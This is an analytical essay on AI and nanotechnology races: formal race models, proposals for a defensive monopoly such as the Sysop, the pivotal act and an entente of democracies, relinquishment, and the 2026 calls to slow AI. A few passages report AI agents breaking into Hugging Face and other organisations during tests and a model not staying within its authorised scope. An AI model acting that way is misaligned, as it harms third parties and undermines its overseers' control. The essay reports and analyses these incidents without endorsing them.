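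Adding teams usually increases the risk, because more competitors mean a smaller gap between the top two. But with private information, µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

AI companies should not always hide their progress, because a leader who learns that its lead is large can be careful without falling behind. Ignorance can also make companies fear their rivals too much, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor who overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so increase the risk. The rivalry scenario of 1991 had similar problems, as military planners prepared for what other countries might be able to do.

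### How far to trust the models

Armstrong and colleagues built a trade-off between safety and winning into their 2013 model through the score c − s, so the model cannot show that racing makes developers cut safety. It shows how far developers would cut safety if the trade-off exists. If the safest design were also the easiest, as Merkle claimed for replicators, the score would be wrong and there might be no race to the bottom.

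The model also assumes that enmity is the same between every pair of teams and that each team chooses its safety level only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects every firm equally.

Later researchers changed some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers make a series of choices, and unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. It finds that a state that is behind waits until it has caught up with the leader if the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable.

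There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-person race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

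The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90 percent maximum would play more safely than those facing 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The effect of being ahead was weak and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

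On average, winners in the experiment made more unsafe choices than losers. This fits the idea that careless competitors lead, although the rules made unsafe moves faster. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that AI companies will cut safety, partly because each player risked only a personal setback, while the main fear about AI is that one developer's mistake would harm everyone.

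*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats that harm as shared by all AI companies. In its illustrative calculation, the time lost to racing matters more than the amount of computing power devoted to safety. Three racing companies take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they use to make AI more capable, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. If the companies still race but must each devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the chance is 53.6 percent.

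Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set how the companies respond to the commercial prize so that they would race at that speed. His figures therefore show what would follow if companies raced this hard, but are not independent evidence that they do. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no setting produces the assumed behaviour.

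Gan's model also supports a kind of openness that the 2013 model does not include. If every company published its discoveries immediately, he argues, nobody could get ahead and each would slow to the coordinated pace. In the 2013 model, the danger is greatest when teams are equally capable, because a team with no lead takes no precautions. The outcomes differ because a team in the 2013 model can still win by skipping precautions, whereas Gan's companies would all share the result. He acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

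### When the winner can lose too

A nanotechnology race could have a winner. The state that built the best weapons first might dominate the others, and the weapons would do what it wanted. An AI that nobody can control may defeat the winner along with everyone else. (A runaway replicator would also have killed its makers, but Merkle thought engineers could easily avoid building one. Nobody knows of a similarly easy way to keep a superhuman AI under control.)

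In principle, this gives even a selfish government a reason not to race. Suppose two equally matched states each have an enmity of 0.5 on the 2013 model's scale. If the technology is controllable and they do not go to war, racing gives each state an even chance of winning and is worth 0.75. Letting the other side win is worth 0.5, so racing is better. But if a race has a probability r of producing an AI that nobody controls, racing is worth only 0.75 × (1 − r). Conceding is still worth 0.5 if the other state would take full precautions when left alone, so it becomes the better choice once r is above one third.

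*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for states that race. At that risk, conceding in my example is better than racing only if enmity is below about 0.26. With an enmity of 1, conceding is worth nothing, so a state would race unless disaster were certain. The choice depends heavily on whether leaders consider a rival's victory as bad as losing control of the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

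The example also assumes that the rival will be careful if left alone, which many supporters of racing would deny. They tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

Fear can also stop companies from racing. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms race when the hazard is low and both hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A firm that underestimates the hazard may therefore start a race that better-informed firms would have avoided. This is another way for Shulman and Armstrong's optimists to determine how fast others move.

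A high risk does not deter anyone who thinks it would remain even if they stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which, once AI passes a certain level, the chance of collapse remains even if every firm stops. Each firm then weighs the gains from continuing against only the *additional* risk of doing so. If the danger is severe but no longer growing, the firm continues, and a higher level of danger can even prolong the race. Yudkowsky reasoned somewhat similarly in 1999, when he accepted a dangerous AI project because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world anyway.

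### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the formula s = D/e, in which a developer can maintain more safety when its lead is larger. The policy change is good evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, although it does not show that Anthropic then skipped any particular precaution.

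Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both paused some training that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

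OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training of its latest models after another incident and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

These decisions are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which companies with close rivals would take almost no precautions. OpenAI gave up a release without any agreement that its competitors would hold back too. But the companies acted after visible failures that could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Developers bear much of the risk of such failures themselves, as in the 2019 model, so they have a commercial reason to be careful.

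A company has less reason to be careful about a danger that would fall mostly on other people and that has not yet caused an incident. Even a company that holds back may not reduce the danger much, because its rivals can continue. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace of the common rule, the others slow only partway to that pace. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not limit their speed.

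## Should one trusted group get there first and stop the rest?

One way to end a dangerous race is for a trustworthy group to win it and then stop everyone else. Drexler proposed something close to this in 1986, and researchers and company executives have since proposed versions of it for AI. The winner would hold a defensive monopoly, meaning exclusive control of a dangerous technology, sought in order to stop others from misusing it. The proposals differ over who should hold the monopoly and what would prevent the holder from abusing it. None gives rivals a convincing reason to let someone else acquire it.

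### Drexler's leading force

Drexler assumed that somebody would get assemblers first, and called them the "leading force". His minimum condition, in chapter 11 of *Engines*, was that this force must not be an oppressive state. In chapter 12 he looked for a strategy that would meet this condition without provoking a war.

He rejected a balance of power because he thought a lag of one day could be fatal with fast replicators or advanced AI. During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep up militarily. Developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union might keep the two sides level, but he compared the result to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, where the first to shoot survives. He rejected conquest because it meant occupying countries with nuclear weapons and then trusting the conqueror. He expected a secret crash programme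 to be discovered because it would involve too many people for too many years, and he warned that the Soviet Union might attack "while they still could."

The remaining option was for the democracies, which already led in software and biotechnology, to stay ahead together. They needed "a lead that is comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who feared losing might panic. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later used the same idea in a model where a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions.

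Drexler wanted the lead mainly because he expected weapons to come before defences. A dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and engineers would need assemblers to build the defences. In the meantime, the leading force could hand out assemblers that made only safe products, so that others would have less reason to steal the technology or reinvent it. It could also destroy the records of the protein machines that had built the first assemblers, so that nobody could retrace its steps. Drexler thought these tactics would only buy time. Permanently preventing independent development would require totalitarian policing of the whole world, which he considered about as dangerous as the replicators.

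In Drexler's plan, the leading group would use its head start to build active shields, which would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs. Engineers and hobbyists would pit attackers against defenders inside sealed laboratories, then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. If automated design systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead would allow as much design work as humans could do in a million years. As evidence that defence was possible, Drexler pointed out that cells and immune systems still hold off molecular invaders after a billion years of competition.

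He relied on democratic institutions to keep the leading force trustworthy. He thought these institutions should have checks and balances, work as openly as their mission allowed, and change their objectives slowly enough that even opponents could have some confidence in them. The democracies might offer the Soviet Union a part in the work. He reasoned that if they were strong and avoided threatening any government's control over its own territory, their opponents would presumably see no advantage in attacking.

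Drexler's own argument in chapter 11 seriously weakens this reassurance. He had argued there that active shields would succeed partly because they would never face an attack by another great power. If the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, the leading force would probably use its temporary superiority to make sure "that no opponents are allowed to catch up," so the shields would have to deal only with whatever people could build in secret. The defence therefore works best after the leader has disarmed its rivals, or at least stopped their research. A Soviet leader who read both chapters would have learned that his country could keep its territory but might lose the ability to defend it.

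### Is a shield a weapon?

Drexler knew that most defences can also help an attacker. A system in orbit that shoots down missiles could also shoot down an opponent's satellites. He proposed letting an automated system, rather than generals, decide when to fire. It would respond only to massive flights of missiles and could not identify which side had launched them, so it would protect both sides, as a mountain range did in earlier wars. Foreign inspectors could check the designs and important production steps to confirm what the system would do, without learning how to build one.

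This answer is good for missiles, because a mass launch is unmistakable, but weaker for replicators. A replicator in a foreign laboratory might be part of a weapon, a factory or a defence against somebody else's weapon, and a global shield would need a rule for whether to destroy it. Whoever defines "dangerous" in that rule therefore decides which governments may have replicator weapons. Even a shield that applied its rules impartially could leave one state in charge, if that state wrote them.

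Bill Joy worried more about malfunction. He argued in 2000 that nothing could prevent a shield from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the living world it was built to protect. He thought shields against genetic engineering and robotics would have the same problem, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the original threats.

Drexler's best reply, made before Joy raised the objection, is that engineers can make systems extremely reliable by adding spare parts. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With one spare cable, the bridge will probably fall within a few decades. With five spares, it should last far longer than ten million years, because six cables would have to break on the same day. But this works only if the cables fail independently. Spares don't help if they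 all share a fatal design error, so he also wanted separate teams to design separate systems that could check one another.

In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal" because he understood them to put weapons of mass destruction under an artificial mind's control. To make defence safer, he suggested spreading simple machines through the air, the oceans and the ground before any attack, with no command centre for an enemy to capture. Each machine would constantly broadcast an all-clear signal, and its neighbours would attack if the signal weakened, so jamming it would set off the defence. Healthy parts of the swarm would also destroy any part that malfunctioned.

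Marlow admitted that if the swarm went wrong on a large scale, it would go wrong everywhere at once and nobody could stop it. His design protects against a captured headquarters or a local fault, but, as Drexler had pointed out, machines built to one plan share its mistakes. The swarm also could not be ready before the first dangerous machines existed, so Marlow suggested putting a large fusion bomb in every early nanotechnology laboratory.

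### An AI in charge of matter

Around 2000, Yudkowsky proposed giving the monopoly to an AI he called the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he described it as an operating system for the Solar System. People could do almost anything with the matter they owned, but any attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail, like a forbidden command on a computer.

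Yudkowsky began from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in many independent communities. He could not see why such a world would stay peaceful. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressive superintelligence could destroy everyone who lacked a superintelligence's protection. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could stop him. Yudkowsky therefore wanted one underlying authority in either case.

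He compared letting many superintelligences arise separately to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each of a hundred superintelligences has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With a single superintelligence, the risk would be only 1 percent. This argument for a monopoly depends on one aggressor being able to overcome the rest, and on the single AI being as safe as each of the hundred. If its builders rushed to finish first, its chance of being hostile might be well above 63 percent.

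Drexler had relied on laws and institutions to restrain the leading force, but only its own design would restrain the Sysop. Yudkowsky argued that people abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that an AI would not necessarily share this tendency. If it didn't, he saw no good reason for a benevolent AI not to "race at maximum speed" towards superintelligence and the greatest possible material power. It would then develop nanotechnology, sweep the Earth with tiny machines, and offer each person a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

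Yudkowsky wanted the AI, rather than its programmers, to decide whether there should be a Sysop. It would choose one only if it expected good results. If no single entity could be trusted with so much power, or if relying on one was unsafe, a well-designed AI would choose many independent civilisations instead. This makes the plan less dogmatic, but it leaves the AI to judge whether it should rule. An AI that has acquired a mistaken goal will judge by that goal, even if it has no desire for power. Yudkowsky soon came to fear such mistakes more than anything else.

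### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named the general idea and set out the case for and against it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could go almost unnoticed in daily life and let its inhabitants pursue very different goals.

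He argued that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races, a point for which he cited Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology. It could stop a rush to colonise space from using up resources that everyone might have shared. A singleton formed before a decisive breakthrough could also share the benefits more fairly than whichever state or company made the breakthrough.

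However, a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. A country with disastrous economic policies can lose ground to its neighbours, lose its people to emigration, or copy what works elsewhere. A singleton's mistakes couldn't be corrected in these ways because it would have no neighbours. It might also be permanent, because surveillance and mind control could let it suppress every challenge from within. Bostrom added that creating a singleton by force would be risky while opponents still had significant power.

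Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, but his paper is not a plan to build one. The definition is so broad that it settles very little about what anyone should do. A treaty organisation strong enough to enforce its rules on every state would count as a singleton, and any singleton can solve global coordination problems more or less by definition. The difficult choices are about who creates it and how much its opponents lose. Bostrom named one likely route, in which an agency gets a decisive lead in AI or molecular manufacturing and uses it to prevent others from catching up. He cited *Engines* for this step, which is the same one that undermined Drexler's promise not to threaten anybody.

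### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the former Singularity Institute, later discussed a more limited use of power, which they called a pivotal act. This is a single action, taken with the first powerful AI, that would prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The AI would have to carry out one very large task safely, but it would not have to govern the world or understand everything people value. Afterward, its makers would have time to think.

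Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, which he repeated in *AGI Ruin* (2022), was an AI that builds nanomachines to destroy every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He used it to indicate roughly how much power such an act would need, because he expected any realistic candidate to be politically unacceptable. He did not recommend doing it. The example closely resembles an active shield, since tiny machines would spread across the world to destroy a dangerous technology, but their targets would be computer chips.

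The first project to build a controllable AI would hold the power, and very little would stop it from abusing that power except its staff's good intentions and the AI's limited task. An AI able to destroy the world's chips could probably also disarm governments, and a company that had used it once might find reasons to use it again.

Andrew Critch, who had worked at the institute, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a company planning to shut down its competitors by force will make enemies of them and the public, and will find it harder to cooperate on safety. He added that others will have good reason to build their own AI before the plan succeeds. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* that no single act has to be pivotal. He wrote that safe AI systems could help with safety research, demonstrate the danger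 convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow.

Critch and Christiano's arguments are more persuasive if there is plenty of time. If the second project is three months behind the first and would destroy the world when it catches up, research and persuasion have only three months to work. Yudkowsky expected that kind of emergency. But the objection that planning a pivotal act intensifies the race applies either way, because competitors react to the plan long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out.

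The institute then stopped believing that a careful project could get there first. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down large AI training runs worldwide and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2024 the institute announced that its main aim was to persuade the major powers to stop developing frontier AI. It had concluded that researchers were unlikely to learn how to make a superhuman AI safe in time, so probably nobody would have an AI fit to perform a pivotal act.

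A halt would still rest on force, but governments would use it to enforce a rule that also applied to them. No member of the agreement would get the superhuman AI that the others had given up. A rival might therefore accept a halt even if it would never accept an American company's pivotal act. It would still need to believe that the Americans had stopped.

### An entente of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something like Drexler's plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, protect its supply chain, and delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents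 would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

Drexler and Amodei both wanted democracies to lead and to share the benefits, and neither thought the lead had to last forever. But Drexler wanted the democracies to look as unthreatening as possible, whereas Amodei openly paired the offer to share benefits with the threat of military superiority. Announcing that threat gives other governments a reason to act before the democratic coalition is strong enough to make them give way. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the strategy would lead to a race nobody could win, because whoever finished first would be unable to control its AI.

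Amodei later argued for tighter export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If China could not get millions of advanced chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only countries with the most powerful AI, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI.

He has since paid more attention to how the winners might misuse AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted democracies to have strong AI for their defence, but worried that their own governments, or AI companies, might use it to seize power. He wanted firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. This matters because voters and courts restrain governments partly through officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and AI could replace many of them.

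By September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. These proposals are hard to combine with the 2024 advice to scale up quickly. A coalition can agree to slow down and still stay ahead, but its rivals will ask whether cooperating means accepting second place permanently.

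### Rivals who sabotage the leader

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected any bid for an AI monopoly to fail because other states would sabotage it. If the United States started a giant project to build superintelligence, China would notice the data centres. It might fear American domination if the project succeeded and a loss of control over the AI if it failed. Either fear would give it a reason to intervene.

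China could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They recommended that states make it more stable by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to compete in areas such as chip manufacturing. In this version no state holds a monopoly, because the threat of sabotage by the others deters each state from seeking one.

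The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it need not guess when the attack will come. Sabotage is useful only before a rival's AI becomes powerful enough to prevent it. A state can easily see data centres but not a better training method, so it may misjudge how close its rival is and strike too late or much too early. If the dangerous stage lasted only a few weeks, a government that needed two months to confirm its spies' reports would get proof too late to act.

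Even so, *Superintelligence Strategy* deals directly with the risk that a rival will attack a programme while it still can. Drexler thought the Soviet Union might do this to a secret programme, but he expected strength and reassurance to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assumed that no reassurance would be enough.

### Drexler's change of mind

Drexler had meanwhile come to doubt some of the assumptions behind his original plan. He wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that the desktop factories he envisioned would make tiny self-replicating machines unnecessary. If industry never uses free-living replicators, a global shield has fewer accidents to guard against, though people might still make them as weapons.

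The specialised AI services described in *Reframing Superintelligence* would similarly remove much of the reason for giving power to a Sysop or racing to build a single AI that decides everything. People could combine the services and use some to check others.

Drexler's views on international politics changed more than his views on AI design. In *Engines*, he had already described a marketplace of simple programs that would sell services to one another, and thought it would be hard for any group to seize because it was spread over many machines. He also wrote that when people build intelligent machines, "we will use them to check and balance one another." But in 1986 he wanted one coalition to keep the lead, and he now looks for agreements that would leave every major power better off.

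His main argument, in a 2018 talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, is that very large gains make fighting over shares less worthwhile. Suppose AI makes the world a thousand times richer, and each doubling of a state's wealth is worth as much to it as the last. A state that owns half the world's wealth today and keeps its half gets about ten doublings. If it takes everything, it gets eleven. If a failed attempt would leave it no richer than it is now, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above ten in eleven, or about 91 percent. If failure would mean a devastating war, the chance has to be higher still.

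This is a good argument that greed need not drive a race, but Gubrud's states were afraid of each other. A government that expects its rival to attack will not be satisfied with a thousandfold increase in wealth that it may not live to enjoy. In 1986 Drexler thought that verifying a ban would require each side to keep experts constantly inside the other's laboratories. He has since argued that AI could also make inspection more acceptable, because automated inspectors might confirm that a state was keeping an agreement without revealing its other secrets. It is uncertain whether AI can do this, and each side would have to trust the inspectors' software.

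### What a rival would do

Good intentions are not enough to make a monopoly acceptable, as a simple example shows. Suppose a rival state values its independence at 1, life under an honest monopoly at 0.8, and life under a dishonest one at 0. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the group seeking the monopoly is honest, so accepting the plan is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Sabotage has a 70 percent chance of stopping the plan, and retaliation lowers the value of the rival's outcome by 0.2 whether or not the sabotage works. If failed sabotage doesn't change how the monopoly later treats the rival, sabotage is worth (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.56) − 0.2, or about 0.67, which is more than accepting the plan.

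The rival therefore does better by attacking, and would prefer to wait only if it were at least about 89 percent sure that the group was honest. If sabotage lowers its payoff by only 0.1, it should attack even if it is certain of the group's honesty, because it would still rather govern itself. A rival that thinks it can catch up may prefer to build its own AI, which is another way to avoid depending on the group.

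Keeping the plan secret only postpones the problem. Drexler doubted that democracies could hide such a programme for long. A rival that discovers a secret programme has less reason to believe what its builders say about their intentions.

Sharing the benefits helps if the rival values them, and so does giving the rival a part in running the project. But a promise to share means little if the holder can later break it without consequence. The promise would be credible only if the rival had some lasting way to stop the holder, which would end the holder's monopoly. This could be the rival's own AI, a veto over how the holder uses its AI, or the ability to destroy the data centres.

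## Can a race be slowed or given up?

A state or company that leads a race can slow down about as much as its lead allows, but giving up is safe only if its rivals do too. The usual objection to stopping is that somebody worse would build the technology. Drexler raised this objection about nanotechnology and AI together in 1986, and Dario Amodei now raises it about AI. The objection is stronger against one country stopping alone than against an agreement between countries. Compliance with an agreement would be easier to check for AI than for assemblers, because the most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips.

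### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

Before Drexler concluded that the democracies should lead, he considered several ways of stopping the research. Individual scientists could refuse to take part, but others would do the work instead. A popular movement might get research banned in a city, a country or an alliance, but only where the public holds power. Even at its most successful, the movement would therefore "merely open the way for a more repressive state" to take the lead.

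He thought this would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. Nuclear bombs can destroy a country but cannot be used to occupy or govern it, so people without them can still resist. An aggressive state with assemblers and AI could rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis".

Drexler found a worldwide ban more promising but almost impossible to negotiate and enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, so a treaty can define what it forbids. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing leads to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits. He saw no natural place to stop. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic replicators and intangible software. He asked how anyone could be sure, in the long run, that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

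Yudkowsky's 1998 remark about Saddam Hussein and Zyvex is a much shorter version of the same argument. It assumes that Iraq could have built an assembler if an American company slowed down. If Brown was right that nobody would get far ahead, a delay at Zyvex was more likely to benefit another laboratory in a rich country than Iraq.

The argument for racing has four premises: the technology is feasible, rivals are close to building it, they are unwilling to stop, and their winning would be worse than the added risk of racing. Suppose that stopping raises the chance of a worse party winning from 20 to 60 percent, and that its victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe that kills everyone. The expected harm from stopping is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of such a catastrophe, so racing is better only if it adds less than 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

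People who use the argument often leave out the starting 20 percent, although a rival may win even if we race. Feasibility, on the other hand, affects the comparison less than one might expect. If nobody can build the technology, neither stopping nor racing leads to the feared outcome, and the racers have mainly wasted their money. (They may also have frightened one another.)

### Joy's case for relinquishment

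In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy observed that nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might one day need little more than knowledge. Drexler had concluded from much the same observation that nobody could enforce a ban. Joy concluded instead that people should not develop the most dangerous of these technologies at all, because nobody could contain them once they existed. He called this *relinquishment* and accepted that it meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

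Bill Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before most countries agreed to ban them by treaty. He thought relinquishment would be difficult but not impossible to verify, and that scientists should adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He also pointed out that the builders of the atomic bomb were at war with an enemy who threatened their civilisation. He saw no such enemy in 2000, and blamed the rush to develop new technologies on habit, commerce and curiosity.

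The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale. Its cheating did not change the outcome of the Cold War, because the United States had other weapons and biological ones were not decisive. Drexler, by contrast, feared a technology that would let a single cheater win everything.

Joy's argument is stronger for the threat he cared about most, terrorists and lone fanatics. They are unlikely to build the first assembler and would depend on what large laboratories had already developed. The objection that someone worse would take the lead if those laboratories stopped is therefore weak here. It does apply to capable rival states, which Joy wrote much less about.

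Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, replied that nobody could relinquish nanotechnology as a whole because it would result from thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, most of them useful and harmless. He argued that stopping them all would take a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

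Kurzweil also found the record on computer viruses reassuring, because defenders had mostly kept up with these self-replicating programs. But defenders learn about new viruses from attacks, and a world that failed once to stop a nanotech replicator might not get another chance.

Max More, a co-founder of *Extropy*, thought a ban would fail without worldwide coercion. He also objected to relinquishment on moral grounds, because he thought it would condemn people to die of ageing and diseases that these technologies might have cured. That harm is real, but its size depends on how much Joy wanted to give up, since a ban on replicators that live outdoors would not have delayed much medicine.

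Robert Freitas's paper on grey goo, published in the same month as Joy's article, called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, meaning machines that forage and replicate on their own. He exempted computer simulations and noted that engineers already knew of safer ways to make replicators. Joy's critics were thus willing to give up something, and much of the disagreement was about what to give up. Drexler's point about small steps is a much stronger argument against giving up "nanotechnology" than against giving up machines that eat the natural world.

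### Choosing what comes first

Bostrom's *differential technological development* is a middle position between racing and relinquishment. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that they can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

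He also explained why a ban that works well enough for one danger may be useless against another. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer still prevents most of the damage if a few factories go on making them, but a ban on replicators that can live outdoors fails completely if a single laboratory releases them.

Bostrom wanted defences against offensive nanotechnology in place before many independent powers had it. In 1986, Drexler had similarly written that activists should press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people were ready for them. Amodei proposed a delay for AI in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a still more powerful successor. Evaluators and safety researchers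 would continue to work during the wait.

In both cases the protective technology depends on the dangerous one. Nobody could build active shields without first having assemblers. Bostrom could therefore ask only for defences before weapons had *spread*, which means that somebody has to hold the dangerous technology for a while without sharing it. His middle position requires, temporarily, the benign monopoly that rivals have reason to resist.

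Amodei (2026) made a similar point about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their safety to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria." He thinks current models are good subjects, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, delay is most valuable shortly before a technology becomes dangerous, which is also when rivals are most tempted to keep going.

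### Calls to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace.

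The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the developers asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They disagreed about how to use that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

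The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that society might need time to "harden" against such abilities. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders. This is useful evidence about the race. People who want to slow down but will not do so alone are in a different position from people who want to race, because an agreement could change what they do.

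Amodei's September essay made the idea more specific, with outside evaluators as the first step and global agreement as the last. But he opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models.

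Neither government welcomed the plan. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said the United States was ahead and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as a way to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. That reaction is understandable, because Amodei asked China to cooperate on safety while supporting measures to keep it behind.

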